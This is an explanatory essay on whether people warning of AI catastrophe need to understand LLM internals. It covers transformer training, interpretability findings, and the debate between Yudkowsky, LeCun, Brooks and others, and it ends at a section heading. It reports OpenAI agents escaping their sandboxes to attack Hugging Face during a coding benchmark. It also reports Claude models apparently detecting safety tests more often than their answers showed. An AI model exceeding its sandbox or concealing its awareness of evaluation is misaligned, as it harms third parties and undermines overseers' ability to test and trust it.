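# Whether Warnings About Advanced AI Require Understanding How the Models Work

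## The dispute and the background it needs

A catastrophic-risk warning about artificial intelligence is a public claim that advanced AI could kill very many people or permanently take control from humanity. Scientists, company executives and independent writers have given such warnings increasingly often since 2023. A common reply is that these people do not know how the technology works. Both sides nearly always use "the technology" to mean the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The usual answer to this reply is that the people giving the warnings do not need to know how LLMs work, and that their critics do not know either.

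In *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (2026), the mathematician and economist Edesess wrote that people who predict disaster "seem not to understand how LLMs work", though he granted that they "could surely explain it themselves when asked". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the other side in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They answered "Probably not" to the question of whether a person who works on AI policy needs to be able to sketch the matrices inside a model. In their view, a little technical knowledge is useful mostly because it lets a person see "how little anybody knows about modern AI".

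This exchange mixes two questions. The first is whether the people who warn about AI lack technical knowledge, which we can check by asking them. Yudkowsky tells of a conference in Washington where two programmers asked people who claimed to work on AI policy to explain the standard design of an LLM, and he was the first who could. (This is his own anecdote, and the people who failed worked on policy in general and had not necessarily warned of anything.) The second question is whether a lack of technical knowledge would matter. Testing people can't answer that, because the answer depends on what a given warning is based on. People who think it always matters hold what can be called the knowledge requirement: a warning about AI deserves weight only if the person giving it understands how the models work inside.

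Objections to the warnings also come in two kinds. A credibility objection discounts a warning because of who gives it. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer makes one purely about motive, not knowledge, in *The death of humanity* (2026): "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something". A content objection holds that some fact about the models makes the warning false or unlikely. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes one in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that making LLMs bigger will not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If someone with nothing to sell gave the same warning, Messer's objection would no longer apply, but Newport's would be just as strong as before.

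Many critics raise a credibility objection and a content objection together. Edesess, for example, makes a credibility objection by remarking that the doomers do not seem to understand LLMs. Edesess then makes a content objection, explaining that a Microsoft chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him because its training text included romance novels. A reader could accept either objection and reject the other.

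### How a large language model is made

Unlike an ordinary program, which consists of rules that a person wrote, an LLM consists mostly of numbers that nobody wrote. In *The Future of Everything Is Lies*, aphyr calls such a model "a giant pile of linear algebra". Linear algebra operates on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, often a word or a piece of a word. Each token on the list has its own row of numbers, called a vector.

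What happens to those vectors next depends on the architecture, the layout of the network that its designers fix before training starts. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed at Google for machine translation. Its central step, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token the network computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of that token and the ones before it, by multiplying the two rows number by number and adding up the products. A high total means a good match. A function called softmax turns the totals into shares that add up to one, and the token receives a blend of the values in those proportions. In symbols:

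Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of d keeps the totals from growing too large for training to work well. In the sentence "The nurse dropped the vase and it broke", the query for "it" might match the key for "vase", and the vector for "it" would then take up information about the vase.

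The translation model built by Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers and had six layers in each half. The layers ran eight attention steps side by side, followed by a simpler calculation on each token. At the end, the network assigned every token on the list (about 37,000 in the English–German version) a probability of being next. This description fits on a few printed pages that anybody can read, and it is roughly what someone who "can explain how transformers work" can explain.

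To get a query, a key or a value, the network multiplies a token's vector by a table of numbers called weights, or parameters, but the formulas do not specify their values. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights, and researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. So they start with random values.

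Pretraining improves on the random start. Developers feed the network passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and for each passage the network computes probabilities for the next token. A score, the loss, measures how bad the prediction was; the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 2 percent, the loss is about 3.9. At 90 percent it would be about 0.1. Calculus then supplies, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and an algorithm moves each weight a tiny step that way:

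new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

This is gradient descent, and pretraining repeats the cycle of prediction and correction over trillions of predictions. Engineers don't pick any of the weights by hand. Quanta Magazine compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

The scale of training has changed far more than the principle. The larger of the 2017 models took three and a half days to train on eight chips. Pretraining a leading model now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

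Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Further training, called post-training, changes the weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded kinds of output more likely. The score may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Next-word prediction is therefore only one stage of training, as The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out in criticising a popular account of what AI is. That account's omission of the later stages matters because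 Bengio and colleagues found that in the year before their February 2026 report, improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

Engineers call that time of use inference. It is a separate phase from training and ordinarily doesn't change the weights, as training does. When a person types a question, the network computes probabilities for the next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers also wrap models in software that lets them search the web, run programs and work at a task over many steps. A model set up this way is called an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the split between training and inference is a feature of current methods that need not hold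 for others. A treaty that relied on it would need rewriting if the algorithms changed.

The phrase "how the models work" can refer to a model's architecture, its training process, or the mechanisms in its trained weights that process text. Together these make up the model's internals. Engineers design the architecture and the training process, but nobody designs the mechanisms.

### How strong a warning is

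Warnings also differ in the strength of their claims. The weakest claim is that the risk deserves attention. Someone who makes it is asking for effort or money but doesn't have to put a number on the risk.

A stronger sort of warning states a probability, which people in the industry call a "p(doom)", as Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explains. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was backing up Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a public warning. Two months later Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily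 as they could. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's is for extinction by a deadline and Christiano's is for a takeover, which some people might survive. Christiano's also assumes a carelessness that he hopes the world will avoid.

The strongest kind of warning is that catastrophe is nearly certain. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen" if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions. This claim is also conditional, since Yudkowsky was not predicting that somebody would build such an AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the article at length.

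The best-known warning contains several of these claims at once. On May 30, 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published one sentence for people to sign. The sentence calls for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, on a level with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. No leader from Meta signed. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short, explaining in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that people find it hard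 to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help.

The sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so its wording puts it among the weakest warnings. But the organisers headed their press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the risks, while the sentence compares only their priority. Newspapers then reported that experts were warning of extinction.

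This surprised one of the signatories, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security. Two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. That reading is a stretch, because the statement uses the word "extinction", and Schneier conceded that he should have paid more attention to it. He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signatories saw runaway AI as some way off and dependent on a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They were guessing at what other people believed, and Schneier is only one signatory. Still, his case shows that a signature on the statement does not reveal what probability, if any, the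 signatory had in mind.

### Who warns and who objects

The people who warn about advanced AI fall roughly into four groups. The first is the academic pioneers, above all Hinton and Bengio, who did much of the research that today's models rest on. The second is theorists outside the laboratories, including Yudkowsky, Soares and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their side of the debate began in online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

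Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down yet.

The last group is executives, some of whom also signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that summer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a longer warning and promised to let in outside evaluators. *To regulate or not to regulate AI?* (Mafinyani, 2026) reports that Altman matched the promise within a day and that Elon Musk endorsed the warning.

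The objectors are at least as mixed. Some, like Newport, are computer scientists who think the technology cannot do what the warnings require. Some are business people and officials who don't want American AI slowed down, and some are cynics who suspect the big companies of inviting regulation to keep smaller rivals out. Scholars of language and of science policy object that the public already gives technical knowledge too much weight, which is nearly the opposite of the knowledge requirement. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the public takes the builders' word because "surely they know best", and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

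The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a different objection. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can testify to what people inside AI companies believe, and defends him against the charge of being a mere beginner. But Marcus doubts that the companies' staff know much beyond their technical field, and he accuses those who warn about AI of knowing nothing about war.

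## What it means to understand a language model

Anthropic has published both of the slogans that people in this dispute use against each other. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) says, "We understand the math of the trained network exactly". *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet from the same company, says a fundamental problem for AI safety is that "nobody understands how large language models work". Both statements are true because they are about different kinds of understanding.

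Design understanding means knowing which calculations the network's architecture specifies and which data and scores shaped its weights during training. Mechanistic understanding means knowing what the trained weights do with a piece of text, well enough to say which steps led from a particular question to a particular answer. Behavioural understanding means knowing what a model tends to do in which circumstances, whatever happens inside it. People can have one kind without the others. A teacher who has read a hundred essays written by chatbots may be very good at predicting what a chatbot will write without knowing how chatbots are trained.

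The claims "we know exactly how they work" and "nobody knows how they work" can both be fair, because the first is about a language model's design and the second is about its mechanisms. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box", since researchers know exactly what is happening mathematically but don't know what it means.

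### Who understands what

Design understanding is common. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people must understand the network, the training procedure and the objective, because they had to write the code for all three to build a model. Much of this code is free online, and understanding gradient descent requires only calculus. Fewer people understand the design of any particular commercial model, because companies keep many details of their data and training secret.

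Even the designers often know that a design works without knowing why. Each layer of a transformer contains, besides attention, a simpler calculation on each token, and researchers call the units of that calculation neurons. In the 2017 transformer a neuron multiplied the token's vector by its own row of weights and added up the products. It passed the total on if it was positive, and otherwise passed on zero. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, tried out alternatives in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). In one of them, SwiGLU, the neuron computes two totals, a and b, from two separate rows of weights, and its output is

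(a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)) × b

Networks with SwiGLU predicted text better, and many later models adopted it, including Meta's Llama. Shazeer gave no serious explanation of why it works. He joked of SwiGLU and its relatives, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Engineers know exactly what a SwiGLU neuron computes, because they wrote the formula, but they use it because models with it scored better.

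Behavioural understanding comes from use and testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the companies test a model much as they would test a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. Ordinary users gain a rougher understanding. Gyges notes, for instance, that models tend to work better for people who are polite to them. Developers probably understand their own models' behaviour best, since they run the most tests and start before anybody else has access, but their understanding is patchy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security, which suggests it had not expected the attack. The agents also left so much evidence that the outside investigators handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which the investigators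 described as often unreliable.

Nobody has a mechanistic understanding of more than small parts of an LLM. One of the better-known parts does addition. A model can't memorise every possible sum, so training must have produced some way of adding, and Gyges summarises the research on how it works. The network seems to represent each number as a position on a circle or helix, and to add two numbers by making one rotation and then the other. For example, on a dial with ten positions, starting at 3 and turning 7 places leads to 0, the last digit of 73 + 37. If a user asks the model how it got the answer, it replies that it carried the digits, as children learn to do at school.

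Anyone can check that the model adds correctly, and anyone who knows about pretraining can see why being able to add would lower the loss on text that contains sums. But a person who knew both things would not guess that the model uses rotations to add, and the model's own explanation of its method would mislead them.

### Why a small model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9

In 2024, people online were passing around a question that chatbots got wrong. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the chatbots said 9.11. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky tells how researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, tracked down the mistake in a small model called Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

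The Transluce researchers did most of their work before anyone asked the question. When a model processes text, each of its internal components produces a number, called its activation, which is large when the component responds strongly. The researchers gathered statistics on every component, noting which words and sentences produced its highest activations. No person could read all the results, so they trained a second AI to summarise them in English.

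Then they asked the small model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it gave the wrong answer. They looked up the places with the strongest activations, especially at the word "bigger", and read the summaries. Some of the strongest had to do with the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. This made sense of the error, because a date or verse written 9.11 comes after one written 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations and asked again, the model answered correctly.

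That last step shows that the activation was contributing to the answer, because suppressing it changed the answer. A summary such as "Bible verses" only describes which texts accompanied high activations in the past. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, applauded because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside an LLM and remove it to fix a problem. He added that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program written by a person.

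The demonstration doesn't show how the model compares two decimals when it gets them right, which is the mechanism one would most like to understand. It also doesn't show why the model treated the numbers as dates in this sentence, or what else the suppressed activations do. Yudkowsky himself cautions that knowing something related to each of millions of activations is not the same as knowing everything about the meaning of a single one.

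Suppressing part of a model can also mislead researchers. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its functions. So even if switching off the dates and verses had changed nothing, that would not have shown they were irrelevant. In other experiments, researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, but they could still change the model's information about that concept by editing somewhere else.

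Still, nobody could have found the Bible verses in any other way. Everyone who had tried the question knew about the behaviour, and Llama's builders knew its architecture and training process, but none of this pointed to the verses.

For contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that its engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the program's play. The engineers would not have added a part without knowing what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares rate the understanding that interpretability has achieved at less than a thousandth of what Deep Blue's builders had, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

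Even someone who completely understands a system's mechanism can't always predict what it will do. Deep Blue's engineers knew how it worked, but they couldn't work out its next move in their heads, because otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov without it.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the black box

In the autumn of 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began telling governments that AI models were no longer black boxes, starting with a letter to President Biden. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), who says he signed the letter, describes it as a protest against the broad definitions in Biden's executive order on AI, which the signatories thought would stifle open-source AI. (Open-source models, loosely speaking, are ones whose weights anybody can download.) The letter acknowledged that people who want safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but it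 asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without naming the advancements. The firm later made the same claim in evidence to the UK Parliament.

On December 6, Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, presented the claim at a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models".

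Casado's defense of open source depended on this being true. He argued that thousands or even millions of people pore over each line of published code and find its flaws. That is a good argument about code, but an LLM consists mostly of weights, and nobody can spot a flaw by reading through billions of numbers. Publishing a model gives everyone its architecture and weights without revealing its mechanisms. The sentence about the black box was meant to remove this objection.

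The signers of the letter to Biden included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm; Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta; the programmer John Carmack; and the economist Tyler Cowen. Interpretability researchers, whose work would have had to provide the solution, rejected the claim. Nanda said, "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". Leo Gao, who did early interpretability work at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

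Carmack then explained that he hadn't proofread the letter. He said the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory went back to either government to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares are on the opposite side of this dispute and clearly enjoy telling the story, but Casado's public statement does contain the claim.

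LeCun and Carmack have as much design understanding as almost anyone, yet both signed a statement that made a false claim about mechanisms. Carmack didn't check the text before signing, and his signature, like Schneier's on the extinction statement, was a poor guide to what he believed.

### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers had made real advances by then, and more followed. Amodei reviewed these advances in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and still concluded that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

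Amodei's history begins with models that classify images. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons in them that responded to recognisable things, such as wheels or cars. They could also see how these neurons fitted together. For example, the car neuron responded when wheel neurons in earlier layers were active. When Amodei's colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, they found a few neurons like that, but most seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. They called this superposition. A network that spreads each concept over several neurons can represent more concepts than it has neurons, but it is very hard to interpret.

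To address this, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the jumble down into many separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3 percent.

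Anthropic then traced how features act on one another in what are called circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Candidate rhymes for "grab it" were already active at the break between the lines, and the model composed the second line to end with one of them. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

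Such results made Amodei optimistic. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he said he would bet strongly that researchers could dependably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes 2024 and 2025 as a disappointing time for interpretability research. Teams that mapped the features of the same model produced different maps. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

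In 2026 researchers turned back to single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from autoencoders. A researcher tracing how a model produced an output needs about as few neurons as features, so the autoencoder may not always be necessary.

Then, on October 15, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which attacked a view he had helped to establish. A standard example for that view was a neuron in an early image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to the pointed, V-shaped outlines that both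 have. It also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and rounded shapes suppress it. On this view, a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones during training, so its responses look unrelated to somebody who sees only the end result.

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A SwiGLU neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two directions, called poles, separately. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

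In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi warns against comparing the 90 percent with a much lower figure from 2023, as some readers do. Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One reason the figures are not comparable is that they are for different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison: Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and the greater uncertainty is over what counts as one main meaning.

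Nanda thinks Cammarata sets that standard too low. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also argues that a correct label for a neuron does not fully describe what it does. His deliberately silly example is that a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with a neuron for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world. The reasoning is sound, because knowing each neuron's label is not enough to know what the neurons do together.

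Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper was still to come when it appeared. Arora and colleagues' finding from earlier that year fits the hypothesis only loosely, because a short list of neurons can be enough to trace an output even if some of those neurons have several meanings.

Anthropic has built a tool that turns activations into readable text. *Autocodificadores del Lenguaje Natural*, a Spanish summary of the work, reports that when the company used the tool in safety tests, the results suggested that two Claude models detected they were being tested more often than their answers indicated. Behavioural testing would miss this sort of thing. But the readable text is itself the output of a trained network, so researchers still have to find out when to trust it.

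These results count against the most pessimistic view. Gyges raises the possibility that a network could be so well optimised, with nothing in it wasted, that there might be no explanation of what it does smaller than the network itself. Cammarata's neurons, if the labels hold up, are far more orderly than that. But orderly neurons don't yet explain how a model reaches its answers, and the people who audit models don't talk as if they had such an explanation. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps from interpretability, to keep up. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomed Cammarata's announcement but still judged the field to be "very far from being solved".

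### Whether "black box" is too strong

Researchers who have an LLM's weights can read every number, record every activation and change either one, but they lack an interpretation of the numbers. Quanta Magazine likens this access to having a perfect map of somebody's brain and an electrode on every neuron, which no neuroscientist has ever had. To these researchers, an LLM is not a black box in the engineering sense of a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden.

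The essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* still defends the phrase "no idea". It argues that, by default, people learn little more from looking at a model's numbers than from looking at an encrypted calculation without the key. Several commenters replied that the phrase was an exaggeration. One pointed out that by the same standard we don't understand weather or rocket exhaust, yet we forecast the weather and fly rockets. Engineers can't steer exhaust once the rocket has fired, but they can shape the engine. Similarly, developers may not be able to edit a finished model predictably, but they can choose what to train it on, and the results are often quite predictable. For example, the commenter was sure that every LLM that plays chess well was trained on a lot of chess. Another commenter compared LLMs to most drugs and new plant varieties. Biologists can't straightforwardly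 explain why these do everything they do, but the commenter thought it would be misleading to tell the public that nobody has any idea how they work.

Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes a similar argument. It argues that a model produces alarming text because it responds to text by generating similar text, and adds, "We know how that part works". But the article grants that Amodei is right about the inner workings.

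The commenters are right that "no idea" goes too far, but their examples mostly show an understanding of the models' design and behaviour, which nobody seriously denies. The weather comparison also overstates how much is known about LLMs. Meteorologists can't say exactly where it will rain in two weeks, but they know what every quantity in their equations means, such as pressure and temperature. For most of the numbers in an LLM, researchers still disagree about whether the number means one thing or several. Whether this ignorance is a reason for fear is a separate question, since people can be ignorant of harmless things.

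### What a knowledge requirement could ask for

If the knowledge requirement were a mechanistic understanding of a whole model, nobody would meet it, including the people who have warned about AI, the people who have offered reassurance, and the people who built the models. A milder requirement would be familiarity with what interpretability researchers have found so far. People could meet that one, but those findings cover only parts of a model, and the accepted interpretation of them has changed more than once since 2023.

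A demand for design understanding is workable because the material is public, a few questions can test whether someone knows it, and plenty of people on every side would pass. But such understanding settles less than those who demand it tend to assume. Someone who knows that pretraining rewards predicting the next token might well conclude that a model chooses its words one at a time with no plan. Anthropic's scientists expected this when they studied how a model writes rhyming couplets, but they found that it planned ahead.

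It is just as reasonable to ask for behavioural understanding, which anyone with access to a model and some patience can gain, but it goes out of date. Somebody who last tried a chatbot in 2024 would know that chatbots wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, but might not know about agents that attack another company's systems during a coding test.

The requirement can therefore be for an understanding of how the models are designed, a recent understanding of how they behave, or both. Edesess granted that the people he criticises could explain how LLMs work, so his complaint must be about something other than their understanding of the design.

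## The argument that those who warn must know how the models work

The argument that people who warn about AI must know how it works is older than today's chatbots. In July 2017 Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilization and said it needed regulating before it was too late. Two days later the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the people who give such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. He said those who do work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a product that works.

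Brooks gave his reasons in an interview with TechCrunch, which the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reprints in part. His examples of people who warn without working in AI were the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees. Brooks said that when we see a person do a task very well, we understand the competence behind it, but that people wrongly apply the same rule to machines. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champions at Go, he said, people thought it could do almost anything. The interviewer objected that Musk's point was about what AI was going to be. Brooks replied by asking what behaviour a regulation passed now would change, which is a fair question about regulation but doesn't answer the objection.

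In 2023, Yann LeCun called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, are rarely the ones who build AI models. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI to the turbojet. He said anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. He called the people who say AI is unsafe "naive".

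In December 2025 the writer Oscar Davies applied a similar standard to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, Davies (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares insist that machines will become intelligent but don't examine the principles on which the machines operate or what those principles would allow. His demand is milder than Brooks's because it doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky and Soares do for a living. They could have met it by adding a chapter on those principles.

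Edesess followed in January 2026, remarking that the doomers seem not to understand LLMs. He grants that they could explain how LLMs work, so he probably means that they fail to draw the right conclusion from it. If so, his real objection is to the content of the warnings, and it depends on whether his own conclusion is correct.

### The credibility objection, premise by premise

Neither Brooks nor LeCun wrote the argument out in full. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

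1. A warning about AI predicts how a certain kind of system will behave.
2. Such predictions are reliable only if the person making them knows the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
3. The people who give the warnings don't know the mechanism.
4. So their warnings deserve little weight.

Premise 1 is true, but most warnings also predict other things. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Prospect quotes, made a claim about the companies when it said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Predictions of extinction also depend on what could kill everybody. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues examined whether nuclear weapons, pathogens, or deliberate changes to the climate could do so. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that they found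 anyone attempting extinction by these means would face serious obstacles. Judging those obstacles requires knowledge of things like viruses and warheads, and an engineer who trains LLMs has no special knowledge of either.

The best case for premise 2 comes from practical experience. People who build machines know how often they fail and which problems hold a project up for years. In a 2018 interview on Econlib, Brooks described a news story announcing that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo. The details described one taxi that made four round trips a day on the same route, with a person in the driver's seat just in case. On his website, Brooks describes fire crews who encountered driverless cars and could neither move them nor communicate with them. A theorist thinking about intelligence in general would be unlikely to predict the fire crews' problem. Someone who predicts the end of the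 world from an impressive demonstration also leaves out all the work needed in between. This is a good reason to listen to practitioners about dates. Hubinger's estimate, for example, is for extinction within a decade, so it depends heavily on how quickly companies overcome such obstacles.

But if it is hard to get anything to work reliably, it is also hard to get safety measures to work reliably. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems when they should have been confined to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI companies don't understand the basics of cybersecurity. He concluded that such incidents are "totally preventable". That same week another practitioner, a safety researcher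 at OpenAI, was more worried and gave the same weakness as one of the main reasons why AI might do "great harm to the world".

Practical experience is also different from knowledge of the mechanism, which premise 2 requires and nobody has for a whole LLM. If reliable predictions require that knowledge, Brooks and LeCun can't make them either.

LeCun's jet engine comparison has the same problem. Aircraft engineers can use thermodynamics and mechanical engineering to explain why a turbojet is safe. LeCun told TIME that making AI safe is a problem "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. So his comparison contrasts naive outsiders with experts who don't exist yet. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn that way because no single crash killed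 more than a planeload or two of people and investigators could study the wreckage, whereas the extinction some people warn about would leave nobody to investigate it.

Premise 3 was a fair description of Hawking and Rees. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled AI researchers in 2016 to make a similar point. By 2023 the premise was plainly false of many prominent people. Hinton and Bengio, who both give such warnings, shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for the research behind today's models. Edesess himself writes that many of the doomers are AI creators.

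LeCun told TIME that he and Hinton disagree because Hinton thinks LLMs are smarter than LeCun does and expects a more intelligent entity to want to take over. LeCun thinks this expectation is wrong because the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are smart and have no wish to dominate anybody. Whether or not this argument is good, it is about animal behavior, and a zoologist who had never heard of a transformer could assess it better than most AI engineers could.

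LeCun has since stopped treating building AI as a qualification, at least for executives. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he dismissed warnings about mass unemployment, saying "Don't listen to CEOs" and recommending economists instead. This is sensible advice about jobs, and since economists don't build AI models, LeCun evidently accepts that people who have never built one can be the best judges of what it will do to the world.

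Even if we grant all three premises, it follows only that Hawking's worry is no evidence by itself. His reasons, if he gave any, could still be good, and someone would still have to examine them.

### Bing's declaration of love

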